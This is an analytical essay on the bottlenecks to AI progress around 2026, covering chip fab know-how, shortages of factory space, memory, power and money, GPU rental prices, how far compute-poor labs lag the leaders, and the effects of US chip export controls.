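Tacit knowledge spreads when experienced people train others, so it travels with them. Ricardo Hausmann, the economist whose work on growth diagnostics supplied the tests for a binding constraint, therefore advises developing countries to attract skilled immigrants and buy foreign firms (*Knowledge moves when people do*, 2013). Programmable Mutter quotes Wang's description of the same process in Shenzhen, where someone might work at an iPhone plant one year and for a rival the next, then start a drone company.

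### Who applies this to AI

The full argument about frontier AI combines claims that different writers make separately. Wang supplies the theory of process knowledge, but he treats compute as the main bottleneck for now. In his *2025 letter*, he credits China's industrial success partly to process knowledge, yet names semiconductors and aviation as the two fields where China is substantially behind. Those gaps are awkward for the theory. Process knowledge may not carry over well from making phones to making chips, or export controls may matter more than he allows.

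CleanTechnica's *China's Chips Manhattan Project And The Semiconductor Skills Race* argues that buying EUV machines does not give a fab the ability to run them at high yield, and that "time, not money, is the binding constraint" on the skills a country needs. The supporting ratings, on a scale of one to five, are the author's own rough judgements and cover American and Chinese chipmaking, not AI development as a whole.

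Others look at the whole AI stack. Kam (2026) argues in *China's AI Start-ups as "National Champions"* that the value of Chinese start-ups depends less on any one breakthrough than on whether they can scale a complete domestic AI capability, including chips and cloud platforms. Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang (2025), in *China Trends #24*, report that some chip professionals expect Nvidia, TSMC and ASML to stay ahead because they innovate together, while others expect Chinese state support to win out. But looking at the whole stack can also point to bottlenecks other than organisational capacity. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, divide the stack into eight layers, from raw materials to applications. They call energy supply and transmission the core binding constraints on data centres outside China, and report that Chinese labs complain of too little compute.

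INSEAD Knowledge's *Europe's Historic Second Chance* comes closest to the general claim. It argues that Europe's bottleneck in AI is "neither talent nor ecosystems" but the capacity to commercialise ideas at speed and scale. However, its own figures suggest that money is also part of the problem, since European start-ups attracted about 12% of global AI venture funding in 2024, against 74% for American ones. It is also mainly about using AI in industry. Quattrucci and Botero Arcila's *Europe has a competitiveness problem. But it's not what you think* is likewise about getting Europe to adopt technology better, which a country could do very well without ever building a frontier model.

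### Whether anyone can test the claim

People often infer organisational capacity from whatever the other inputs fail to explain, so critics can object that the term only labels what is unexplained. If TSMC's success is taken to show that it had the capacity, and the failure of a rival with the same machines to show that the rival lacked it, no result could count against the claim that capacity made the difference.

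The best reply is to test whether measures of organisational capacity predict later results, as economists do for countries. Chacua and Hartog (2026), in *Complexity*, review a framework for quantifying the productive knowledge in an economy. It gives a high score to countries that export many products, especially ones that few other countries can make. Inferring know-how from success is circular on its own, but the score is informative because countries that score high relative to their income have tended to grow faster over the next ten years. An equivalent test for AI would check whether the firms that ramped up one node fastest were also fastest on the next, after allowing for what they spent and when their machines arrived.

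Terafab, the chip factory that Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX are building in Texas, may provide another kind of test, because it has money, instructions and an experienced manager but no workforce that has already made advanced chips together. Peddie, in *Tesla, SpaceX bet big on Terafab*, reports that the first investment is $16.8 billion and that Terafab licenses Intel's newest process. Zafar (2026), in *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager*, reports that the new manager, Gary Jiang, spent 18 years at Intel and ran fabs in Arizona.

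Musk is aiming for volume production in 2028, a schedule he calls "very aggressive" in Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). By Wei's figures, a fab begun in 2026 would be finished in 2028 or 2029 and take another year or two to ramp up. If Terafab reaches competitive yields on Musk's schedule, a new company can acquire organisational capacity quickly by hiring and licensing, so that capacity is not very scarce. If the machines arrive on time but yields stay low for years, the organisational argument becomes much stronger.

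The first news fits neither outcome. *Terafab Delays Prompt Tesla To Weigh Intel As Backup Chipmaker* (Prior, 2026) reported in December that late delivery of critical manufacturing equipment had set the project back. On its face, this favours the view that machines are the limit, even for a well-funded organiser. A supporter of the organisational answer could say that an experienced chipmaker would have ordered earlier, and that organisational capacity includes coordinating suppliers. But if every late machine counts as poor organisation, the critics are right. A fairer rule would treat the delay as an organisational failure by Terafab only if rivals that ordered the same equipment at the same time received it sooner.

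### Whether the shortage would last

Another objection is that the capacity, though real, may not stay scarce, because organisations learn and people move between them. Jiang's move is one example. CleanTechnica also reports that Chinese engineers who gained experience at ASML now work on China's own EUV machine.

The Moscow Times article answers that know-how is increasingly collective, which makes it spread more slowly. Kremer's formula illustrates how hiring some experts can help a newcomer a great deal without making it competitive. Suppose a process has 100 steps, which experts do at 99.9% quality and novices at 97%. A firm of novices keeps about 5% of the product's value. If it hires experts for half of the steps, it keeps 21%, which is more than four times as much but less than a quarter of the 90% that a full team of experts would keep.

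The movement of people can also concentrate know-how instead of spreading it. *Methods and Concepts in Economic Complexity* (2018) argues that firms and countries learn by attracting people, and that people go where their skills combine productively with those of others, so capabilities accumulate in a few places. Hiring doesn't increase the world's total know-how at first, as when Terafab hired a fab manager from Intel. The total grows only as experienced people train new ones, which takes years.

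The shortage is therefore probably temporary, but it could outlast a shortage of machines. ASML can raise its output by a third in a year or two, while CleanTechnica expects the contest over chipmaking skills to take decades. Governments can prolong the shortage by keeping people out. Wang describes how American authorities deported 300 Korean engineers after a 2025 raid on a battery plant in Georgia. He suspects that foreign engineers will now hesitate to take jobs in the United States.

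## What limits the output of AI chips today

The main shortage holding back AI chips has kept changing since the boom began in late 2022. Buyers ran short of advanced packaging in about 2023, power and data centres in 2024 and 2025, and 3 nm wafers and memory in 2026. A shortage of know-how does little to explain these shifts, because it changes slowly. The sequence of shortages comes mostly from SemiAnalysis, and its dates are rough because the shortages overlapped. It describes global supply over periods of a year or two, and does not yet include a shortage of lithography machines.

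### Packaging, then power

In 2023 TSMC could not join processors to memory as fast as its customers wanted. This step, called packaging, is much simpler than making the processor, so TSMC could expand it sooner than it could build fabs, and other firms could take some of the work. Nvidia had Amkor package H200s bound for China, and Google and Amazon have begun to use a rival technique from Intel. By March 2026 packaging was tight but easing, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). Some of that easing is only relative to the supply of processors. TSMC plans packaging and processor capacity together, since it has no reason to install packaging lines for processors it cannot make.

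The next shortage was of buildings with power, seen most clearly in November 2025, when Microsoft had chips it could not plug in. Builders bypassed the grid by generating electricity on site, as Elon Musk had done with gas turbines, but this only partly relieved the shortage. In March 2026 Dylan Patel still saw delays to data centres at Microsoft, Amazon, Google and smaller cloud companies.

Both episodes fit Jensen Huang's claim that no shortage in the supply chain lasts longer than two or three years. But they are a weak test of Patel's forecast for lithography, because packaging lines and data centres are among the quickest parts of the chain to expand.

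### 3 nm wafers and the space to make them

The 3 nm shortage arose because Nvidia, Google, Amazon and, in part, AMD moved their AI chips to the same process at almost the same time. Until then, phones and personal computers had taken most of the output. Many of the ordinary processors and networking chips in the same racks as the AI chips also use the 3 nm process. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

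TSMC was slow to prepare for this. Its capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, and a fab takes two to three years to build, so much of the resulting capacity will not arrive before 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its 3 nm lines above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026 and to move some steps to other fabs. They did not expect TSMC to fully meet demand for another two years.

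They blame a lack of cleanroom space, the dust-free part of a fab where the machines stand. Patel also calls cleanrooms the biggest bottleneck of 2026 and 2027, but he founded the company that published their article, so this is not independent confirmation.

Delivery times and ASML's October warning also suggest that chipmaking machines were not the main limit in 2026. In 2025 Epoch AI put the wait for these machines, which come largely from ASML, at 12 to 18 months. A chipmaker that orders them when construction starts should therefore have them before the building is ready. If ASML's backlog makes the wait longer than the construction time, the machines determine how soon the plant can start production. But ASML's warning was about shortfalls in 2027 and 2028.

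Some evidence suggests that TSMC was short of equipment rather than space. In April it was pulling in all the equipment it could, so it must have had room for some of it, and it already had a finished building in Arizona. But a fab needs many kinds of machine, so neither fact shows that lithography machines in particular were scarce. A finished cleanroom standing idle for lack of an EUV machine would be much stronger evidence of that.

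In the short run, extra 3 nm wafers for AI chips would come mainly from phone makers' share of the supply. Chiam and colleagues expected phones to use 437,000 of these wafers in 2026. If TSMC gave a quarter of them to AI instead, Nvidia could make about 700,000 more Rubin chips. At Patel's rate of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, those wafers would supply about two gigawatts, or a tenth of what the United States was adding that year.

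Wafer prices are a poor measure of this shortage because TSMC has not raised them to match demand and instead chooses among its customers. Patel says TSMC would rather make ordinary processors than AI chips for Amazon, because it expects the processor business to be steadier.

### Memory

The extra Rubin chips would also need HBM, which was scarce for a similar reason. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. By the time prices recovered, they had little empty space in their existing fabs, and Patel expected no significant new ones until late 2027 or 2028. Micron was so short of space that it bought a fab in Taiwan from a maker of older chips.

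In March 2026 he put the price of ordinary memory (DRAM) at about $12 a gigabyte, up from $3 or $4. The increase adds about $100 to the cost of making an iPhone with 12 gigabytes. He expected the price to double again. Memory also accounted for about 30% of that year's capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta.

High prices for ordinary DRAM gave memory makers less reason to produce HBM, which is made from DRAM but was sold at prices agreed in advance. Once ordinary DRAM became at least as profitable as HBM, memory makers gained nothing by switching wafers to HBM. Chiam and colleagues thought buyers would have to offer more in the contracts for 2027.

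HBM also needs about three times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM to store the same amount of data, and HBM4, the newest kind, needs nearly four times as much. A Rubin chip carries 50% more HBM than the first Blackwell chips.

Weak sales of phones and computers would free less memory for AI chips than they seem to. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would free memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's demand for HBM. But that figure counts bits of ordinary memory, and the same wafers would yield only a quarter to a third as many bits of HBM, or 20 to 27% of the year's demand. They also expected shipments to fall by just 10 to 15%. In the same month, Patel thought phone sales might fall further, from 1.1 billion to 800 million.

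Chip designers could use ordinary DRAM instead of HBM, but the chips would be much slower. By Patel's figures, one stack of HBM4 supplies about 2.5 terabytes of data a second, while ordinary memory along the same length of the chip's edge supplies at most 0.13 terabytes, so the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. A lab could sell the slow output cheaply, but Patel sees little demand for it, because the most valuable work is also urgent.

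3 nm wafers and HBM are both in short supply, so more of one adds little to AI chip output without more of the other. In early 2026, TSMC and the memory makers both lacked factory space, so neither had much use for another EUV machine that year. They could not pool their space because converting a memory fab to make processors takes a long time. These estimates date from March, but fabs take so long to build that the shortage of space could have ended by December only if demand had fallen.

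### What chip rents show

If Nvidia could make as many new chips as customers wanted, its old ones would lose value quickly. Patel gives the example of an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024. With unlimited Blackwell chips on sale, it would be worth about $1 an hour in 2026, and with unlimited Rubins, about $0.70 in 2027.

Rents for every type of chip fell in 2025, then rose by 15 to 20% in the first part of 2026, the founder of the data firm Silicon Data said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*. *The Great GPU Shortage* (Nishball, Nanos and colleagues, 2026) reported in April that on-demand rental capacity had sold out. The table gives its figures for one-year contracts and later figures from other indices.

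| Chip and measure | Earlier rent per hour | Later rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contracts | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (April 2026) |
| H100, completed rentals | $2.62 (mid-September 2026) | $2.74 (mid-October 2026) |
| B200, Ornn index | $6.38 (September 2026) | $8.92 (December 2026) |
| B200, SemiAnalysis index | $5.52 (September 2026) | $6.62 (December 2026) |

*H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the October rent for completed H100 rentals and its 4.6% rise over 30 days. Rents for the B200, a Blackwell chip, come from *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the rental market. The two B200 indices differ by more than a third in December, so the direction of B200 rents is more reliable than the exact amounts.

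An H100, now two generations old, costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run, and the October rent was almost twice that. Patel argues that when chips are scarce, the rent depends on what a chip can earn. An H100 produces more and better text running GPT-5.4 than it did running GPT-4, so it is worth more now than when it was new.

Rents for B200 chips rose less on longer contracts in 2026, which suggests that renters expected supply to improve within two years. *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, an article in the Chinese outlet 钛媒体, reports Silicon Data's finding that rents for immediate use were 28% higher in November than in May. Rents rose by 22% on one-year contracts and 14% on two-year contracts.

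Reports in late November suggested the shortage might already be ending. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, from the same outlet, cited brokers who said some start-ups were trying to pass on rented servers they did not need. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11.

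Part of this surplus came from new American restrictions that stopped Chinese customers from using advanced chips in data centres abroad, which left those chips free for others. One cloud executive quoted by Сизов estimated that this freed perhaps a gigawatt, a twentieth of what the United States was adding in 2026. Ornn saw a single small dip in on-demand rents, and Silicon Data saw no effect on demand. SpaceX's new rent was still above both indices for the B200, so the company may simply have been charging too much. The indices are better evidence than a handful of deals, but scarcity looked less certain in December than in April.

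High rents for chips can result from a shortage of either chips or buildings, because tenants rent chips that are already in a building with power. Idle servers help to distinguish the two shortages. Servers waiting for a building point to a lack of sites, while servers that are running without a tenant point to weak demand.

### Power and data centres

Electricity limits how many AI chips buyers can use, not how many TSMC can make. It would reduce production only if buyers cut their orders because they had nowhere to put more chips.

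A teaching calculator from Stanford, which its creators call a toy rather than a forecast, takes the slowest-growing input as the limit on growth. Its default settings have chip production growing by 45% a year, memory bandwidth by 28% and energy for data centres by 15%, which makes energy the bottleneck. But a slow-growing input does not limit growth while there is spare supply. New chips also do more work per watt, so 15% more power supports much more than 15% more compute.

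Delays in getting power are stronger evidence. American data centres can wait years for a grid connection, and Elon Musk told Dwarkesh Patel that the wait for one turbine part ran beyond 2030. Only three companies make the large, efficient gas turbines that utilities prefer.

Dylan Patel replies that data centres can generate power with less efficient machines. He tracks 16 makers of gas-powered generators, whose products include adapted aircraft and ship engines. Nebius, a cloud company, is running ship engines at a Microsoft data centre in New Jersey. Fuel cells and solar panels with batteries are other options. He expects about half of new data-centre capacity to have its own power supply by the end of the decade.

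On-site power costs more, but the extra cost is small compared with the cost of the chips. An efficient gas plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel thinks builders could pay as much as $3,500. For a gigawatt of chips, the difference is $2 billion, or $2.6 billion with 30% more generating capacity to cover cooling and other losses. The higher figure is about 5% of the $50 billion that a gigawatt costs to build. If electricity doubled in price, the cost of running an H100 would rise from $1.40 an hour to about $1.50.

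The grid could also supply more power than it does. Power companies build enough capacity for the hottest days of the year, and much of it sits idle the rest of the time. Patel estimates that batteries and backup plants could cover those peaks and free about 20% of the American grid, or 200 gigawatts. He admits that the regulation would be difficult.

Labour and local consent are harder to secure. A 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 workers, so building 100 gigawatts in the same way would take more than 400,000. The United States has about 800,000 electricians. Builders can reduce the number of workers they need by having factories assemble whole rows of servers with their cooling and wiring, but they have less control over politics. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that opposition to AI construction featured in November's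 American elections and expects it to raise costs.

Companies can usually add data centres much faster than fabs. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas Epoch AI estimates that a new fab takes four to five years, including permits and preparation. The largest data centres can take as long as a fab, though. Meta expected its Hyperion site, of more than 1.5 gigawatts, to take four to five years from announcement to completion.

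Data centres could again become a tighter limit than chip supply before the new fabs open. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese market report from December, describes a worry that Nvidia's customers will receive more chips than they can install. If that happens, GPU rental prices could stay high while chips pile up in storage.

### Whether money is the limit

In the spring of 2026, leading labs had more trouble finding compute than paying for it. Albergotti (2026) reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that several of them worried they had spent too little. He thought that even a lab that spent recklessly would have run into supply limits. OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, to free up compute for other uses. Among the cloud companies, Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion that year and Google about $180 billion.

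Financing had become harder by November. OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war, and cheap open models were also pushing prices down. Customers used more AI, but growth in their spending slowed sharply. Phillips concludes that the industry's costs exceed what it can charge, and that the gap is widening.

The companies that build data centres for the labs felt the financial strain first. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays about 7% on most of its debt because customers with top credit ratings back it. Buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15 to 16%. At those rates, each billion dollars it borrows costs $80 million to $90 million a year more in interest than at 7%. 中财网 reports that Nvidia has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees to support its cloud customers.

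According to the same report, a cloud company can recover the price of a B200 in about nine months at current rents. Nine months of interest at 15% comes to about 11% of the loan, which is easy to afford if rents stay at that level, but bond buyers who demand 15% probably doubt that they will.

The evidence so far is about cloud companies, and it does not show that a leading lab was going without chips for lack of money in late 2026. Financing problems there could still affect the labs, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from companies that have to borrow. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors would rather fund AI in stages, checking the returns on each stage before funding the next. It estimated that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait for those returns. If investors do behave this way, slow construction will also delay funding.

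### The candidates compared

The table applies three of the four tests for a binding constraint to the world's output of AI chips in 2026. The remaining test, about those who need little of the scarce input, is hard to apply here because almost all the leading AI chips need the same wafers and the same kind of memory.

| Candidate | High price or long queue? | Would more of it raise output? | Are companies working round it? |
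|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Queue for 2027 and later | Little, without space for them | By ordering years ahead |
| 3 nm factory space | Sold out | Yes, with more HBM | By running lines above rated capacity |
| Memory factory space | DRAM price about tripled | Yes, with more 3 nm wafers | By buying an old fab |
| Advanced packaging | Easing | Little, without more wafers | By using Amkor and Intel |
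| Power and data centres | Years for a grid connection | No, but more chips would be in use | By generating power on site |
| Money | High for CoreWeave | Little in spring, unclear by December | Through Nvidia's guarantees |

The evidence best supports factory space as the limit on AI chip output in 2026. Adding more space could cause the lithography shortage that Patel predicts, because TSMC and the memory makers all expect to open new fabs in 2027 and 2028, and those fabs will need EUV machines.

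## How far labs with less computing power fall behind

A shortage of AI chips holds back AI progress only if labs with fewer chips build worse models. Several labs, most of them Chinese, have a tenth or less of the American leaders' compute, so their results help show how much difference compute makes. Their results from 2024 to 2026 are better evidence about the limits of single labs and the gap between China and the United States than about what limits AI progress worldwide.

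Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls labs with less computing power "compute-poor". In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two of these labs, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one.

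How far a tenth of the compute should set a lab back depends on how fast the leaders are moving:

lag in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly growth in compute × yearly gain from better methods)

The amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If the leading labs' own compute grows at that rate and methods never improve, a lab with a tenth as much compute is two and a half years behind. The lag is shorter if methods improve, because the smaller lab can use the new methods too. For example, if better methods get four times as much out of the same compute each year and every lab knows them, the leaders advance by a factor of ten a year, and a lab with a tenth of their compute is one year behind. The fourfold figure is only an illustration, but one year is a useful yardstick, and most of the lags that researchers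 measured in 2026 were shorter.

### Three ways to catch up

Epoch AI considers three ways a lab with less computing power might do better than its budget suggests. The lab can invent better methods, copy other labs' methods, or train its models on the outputs of stronger ones. Each helps it catch up only to the extent that it helps labs with less computing power more than those with more.

Scarce computing power may lead a lab to invent more efficient methods. DeepSeek, for example, developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text, and GRPO, a way to train a model by trial and error with less computing power. A lab with small training runs can also try riskier ideas, because a failed run wastes less computing power.

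Finding out which ideas work takes compute, and labs spend most of their compute on experiments. Some inventions, such as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, also save more compute at larger scale. Rich labs can also hire the best people. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still about double after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI concludes that invention probably favours the rich labs, and points out that OpenAI and Google developed scaling laws and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

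Copying is easier to document. Ideas spread as researchers talk to each other and change jobs, and sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough to help another lab do it. Seven months after Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 transformed the prediction of protein structures, a small academic team had built a rival, RoseTTAFold, from little more than a rough description. RoseTTAFold used roughly half the training compute and scored about 80% on a standard test, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

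The best-known case in language models is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, after OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and o1 about 4 × 10²⁵, so DeepSeek came close to o1 with about a tenth of the compute. The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used little compute in the later stages of training. The comparison also leaves out the experiments that preceded each model, and OpenAI had to discover that the approach worked.

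Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold gap in computing power. A lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival would make further progress in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they probably wouldn't do if copying had spared them the research. Rich labs can also copy poor ones, more easily when the poor labs publish their models.

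Training on a rival's outputs, which people in the industry loosely call distillation, is the most promising of the three. A lab asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. It alleges that MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges, which would come to about 100 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. DeepSeek used only around 4 billion tokens to pass much of R1's skill to smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

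The table gives those models' scores on two sets of mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and one set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Active parameters are the adjustable numbers a model uses for each token, a rough measure of its size.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
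| Distilled Qwen, small | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A model with a twenty-fifth of R1's parameters gets most of R1's score on MATH but scores nearly two-thirds lower than R1 on AIME, so MATH alone would overstate how close the smaller model comes. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. It distrusts the MATH estimate because the two differ so much.

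Broader evidence suggests a smaller saving from distillation. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to be several times smaller than the models they come from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. However, distilled models tend to be weaker at recalling facts, and a lab that wants broad reasoning ability still has to do its own training by trial and error. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap by "several times" without closing it. It calls its evidence limited and does not rule out that a lab with less computing power could catch up through a breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

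### The gap late in 2026

Most comparisons are between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models, which only their developers can run. This is a fair proxy for comparing labs with less computing power to labs with more, because Chinese labs make the best open models. The proxy is inexact, though, because Alibaba keeps its best models closed and Amazon, which has plenty of chips, released an open model called Ergo in December.

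Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared each major open model with the first publicly available closed model that had scored as well on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. Kimi was still the best open model on December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. At release, R1 had been 130 days behind, and Kimi K3, the previous Kimi model, had been 95 days behind.

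The lag grew by 29 days between November 4 and December 3 only because time passed. An open model falls a day further behind every day until a better one replaces it, so measuring the lag on a release date makes it look shorter. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi since October 23, as Willison (2026) noted at the time in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Measured on that date, the lag was only 52 days. All three figures are correct, but the longest is almost twice the shortest.

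Cybersecurity tests show a wider gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, reported that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Earlier in the year, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested two older open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap is similar on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months.

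One reason for the difference is that labs can prepare for some tests better than others. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. A developer can train for a well-known test, deliberately or by accidentally scraping its questions from the web, and the score then overstates what the model can do elsewhere. General indices include many well-known tests, so a three-month lag on these indices probably understates the gap in general ability.

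If a tenfold gap in compute should put a lab a year behind, each measured lag implies that the labs with less compute got more out of each unit of it than the leaders did. The last column of the table shows how much more, based on the illustrative rates from the beginning of the section.

| Comparison | Lag in months | Implied efficiency advantage |
|---|---|---|
| General index, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 | 5.6 times |
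| General index, average for early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 | 4.6 times |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | 6–7 | 2.6–3.2 times |
| Tests with public questions | 4–6 | 3.2–4.6 times |
| Tests with secret questions | 8–10 | 1.5–2.2 times |

An advantage of two to five times is about what Epoch AI thinks distillation could provide. The match is encouraging but rough, because nobody outside Moonshot knows how much compute went into Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot used more than a tenth of the compute Anthropic used for a comparable model, it needed a smaller advantage to build its model.

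Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is growing. On Epoch AI's own index, the average gap rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in early 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap around the release of R1 in January 2025, so on its tests open models have since lost ground. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and finds nearly the opposite. On that index, the gap peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then fell to between two and three and a half months. The choice of tests probably explains much of this disagreement. SemiAnalysis divides the history of language models into eras with their own benchmarks, because a test that separated the best models in 2023 may be so easy for 2026 models that it no longer separates them.

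### What the benchmarks leave out

Raschka could compare only publicly available models, and he notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a closed lab holds a model for three months before release, a three-month public lag is really six months. Moonshot may also delay its releases, though a lab that is short of chips and wants attention has less reason to wait.

A benchmark also tests one copy of a model at a time, so it doesn't measure how many copies a lab can run. Parrack argues that the American advantage is mostly in the number of copies, since more compute means more AI workers in the economy and more AI researchers running experiments in parallel. Epoch AI expects the second effect to grow over the next few years. If it does, the gap in ability could widen even if the gap in compute stays the same.

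Benchmarks are also slow to include new kinds of work. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, observes that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models "in a state of perpetual catch-up". His *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A lab needs chips to serve those users, so a shortage of compute could also limit the data it has for training.

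The gap in points can also change quickly. Willison reported that in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another general index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and only three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Six weeks later, it trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

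### Chip export rules as an experiment

The US government has changed the rules on selling AI chips to China several times, for reasons that had little to do with the performance of any one Chinese model. If compute matters a great deal, Chinese models should have fallen further behind when the rules tightened and regained ground when they loosened.

The first export rules, in 2022, barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, so Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to stay within the limits. By CSIS's count, China received 790,000 of them before Washington banned those too in 2023. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20. CSIS projected that China would receive 1.9 million H20s and similar chips in the two years to the end of 2025, about as many chips as Huawei's output over that period. Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and said in December 2025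 that it would also allow sales of the much faster H200.

The loosening is a poor test of what more compute would do because it may have delivered few chips. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reported in September that Chinese buyers were avoiding American chips even where licences existed, and unused licences add no compute. Huang's remark that Nvidia's sales in China had dropped to zero also suggests that few chips arrived.

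The tightening is also a poor test, because a ban on new sales let Chinese firms keep running the chips they already had, and they found other ways to get new ones. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be enough power for about a million H200s, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling and servers.

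Renting chips was legal and at least as important as smuggling them. Chinese labs could not buy Blackwell chips, but they could rent time on them in data centres abroad. Авдеев (2026), in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, relays an estimate from the *South China Morning Post* that China would have the equivalent of a million H100s through foreign clouds in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's entire output for 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s. CSIS left both smuggled and rented chips out of its count, so Chinese labs had considerably more compute than it counted.

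The lag shows no clear response to the rules, which is not surprising given how many ways there are around them. R1 came out more than a year after the 2023 ban, and by some measures Chinese models have been closer to the frontier since then than before. That could mean that chips matter little, but it could equally mean that the ban kept few chips from Chinese labs.

The restrictions of November 2026 may provide a better experiment. Washington had started to look at rented chips that summer, when the release of Kimi K3 drew attention to them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). On November 9, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia was requiring its cloud partners to keep 51% of their business non-Chinese. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that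 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access later that month. Over the same weeks, Parekh writes, Washington and the American labs also moved against smuggling and distillation.

The new limits seem to have had some effect. Downing reports that black-market prices for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. Buyers who pay that much presumably expect a great deal from the chips, so black-market prices can be evidence of a high shadow price in a way that official prices cannot.

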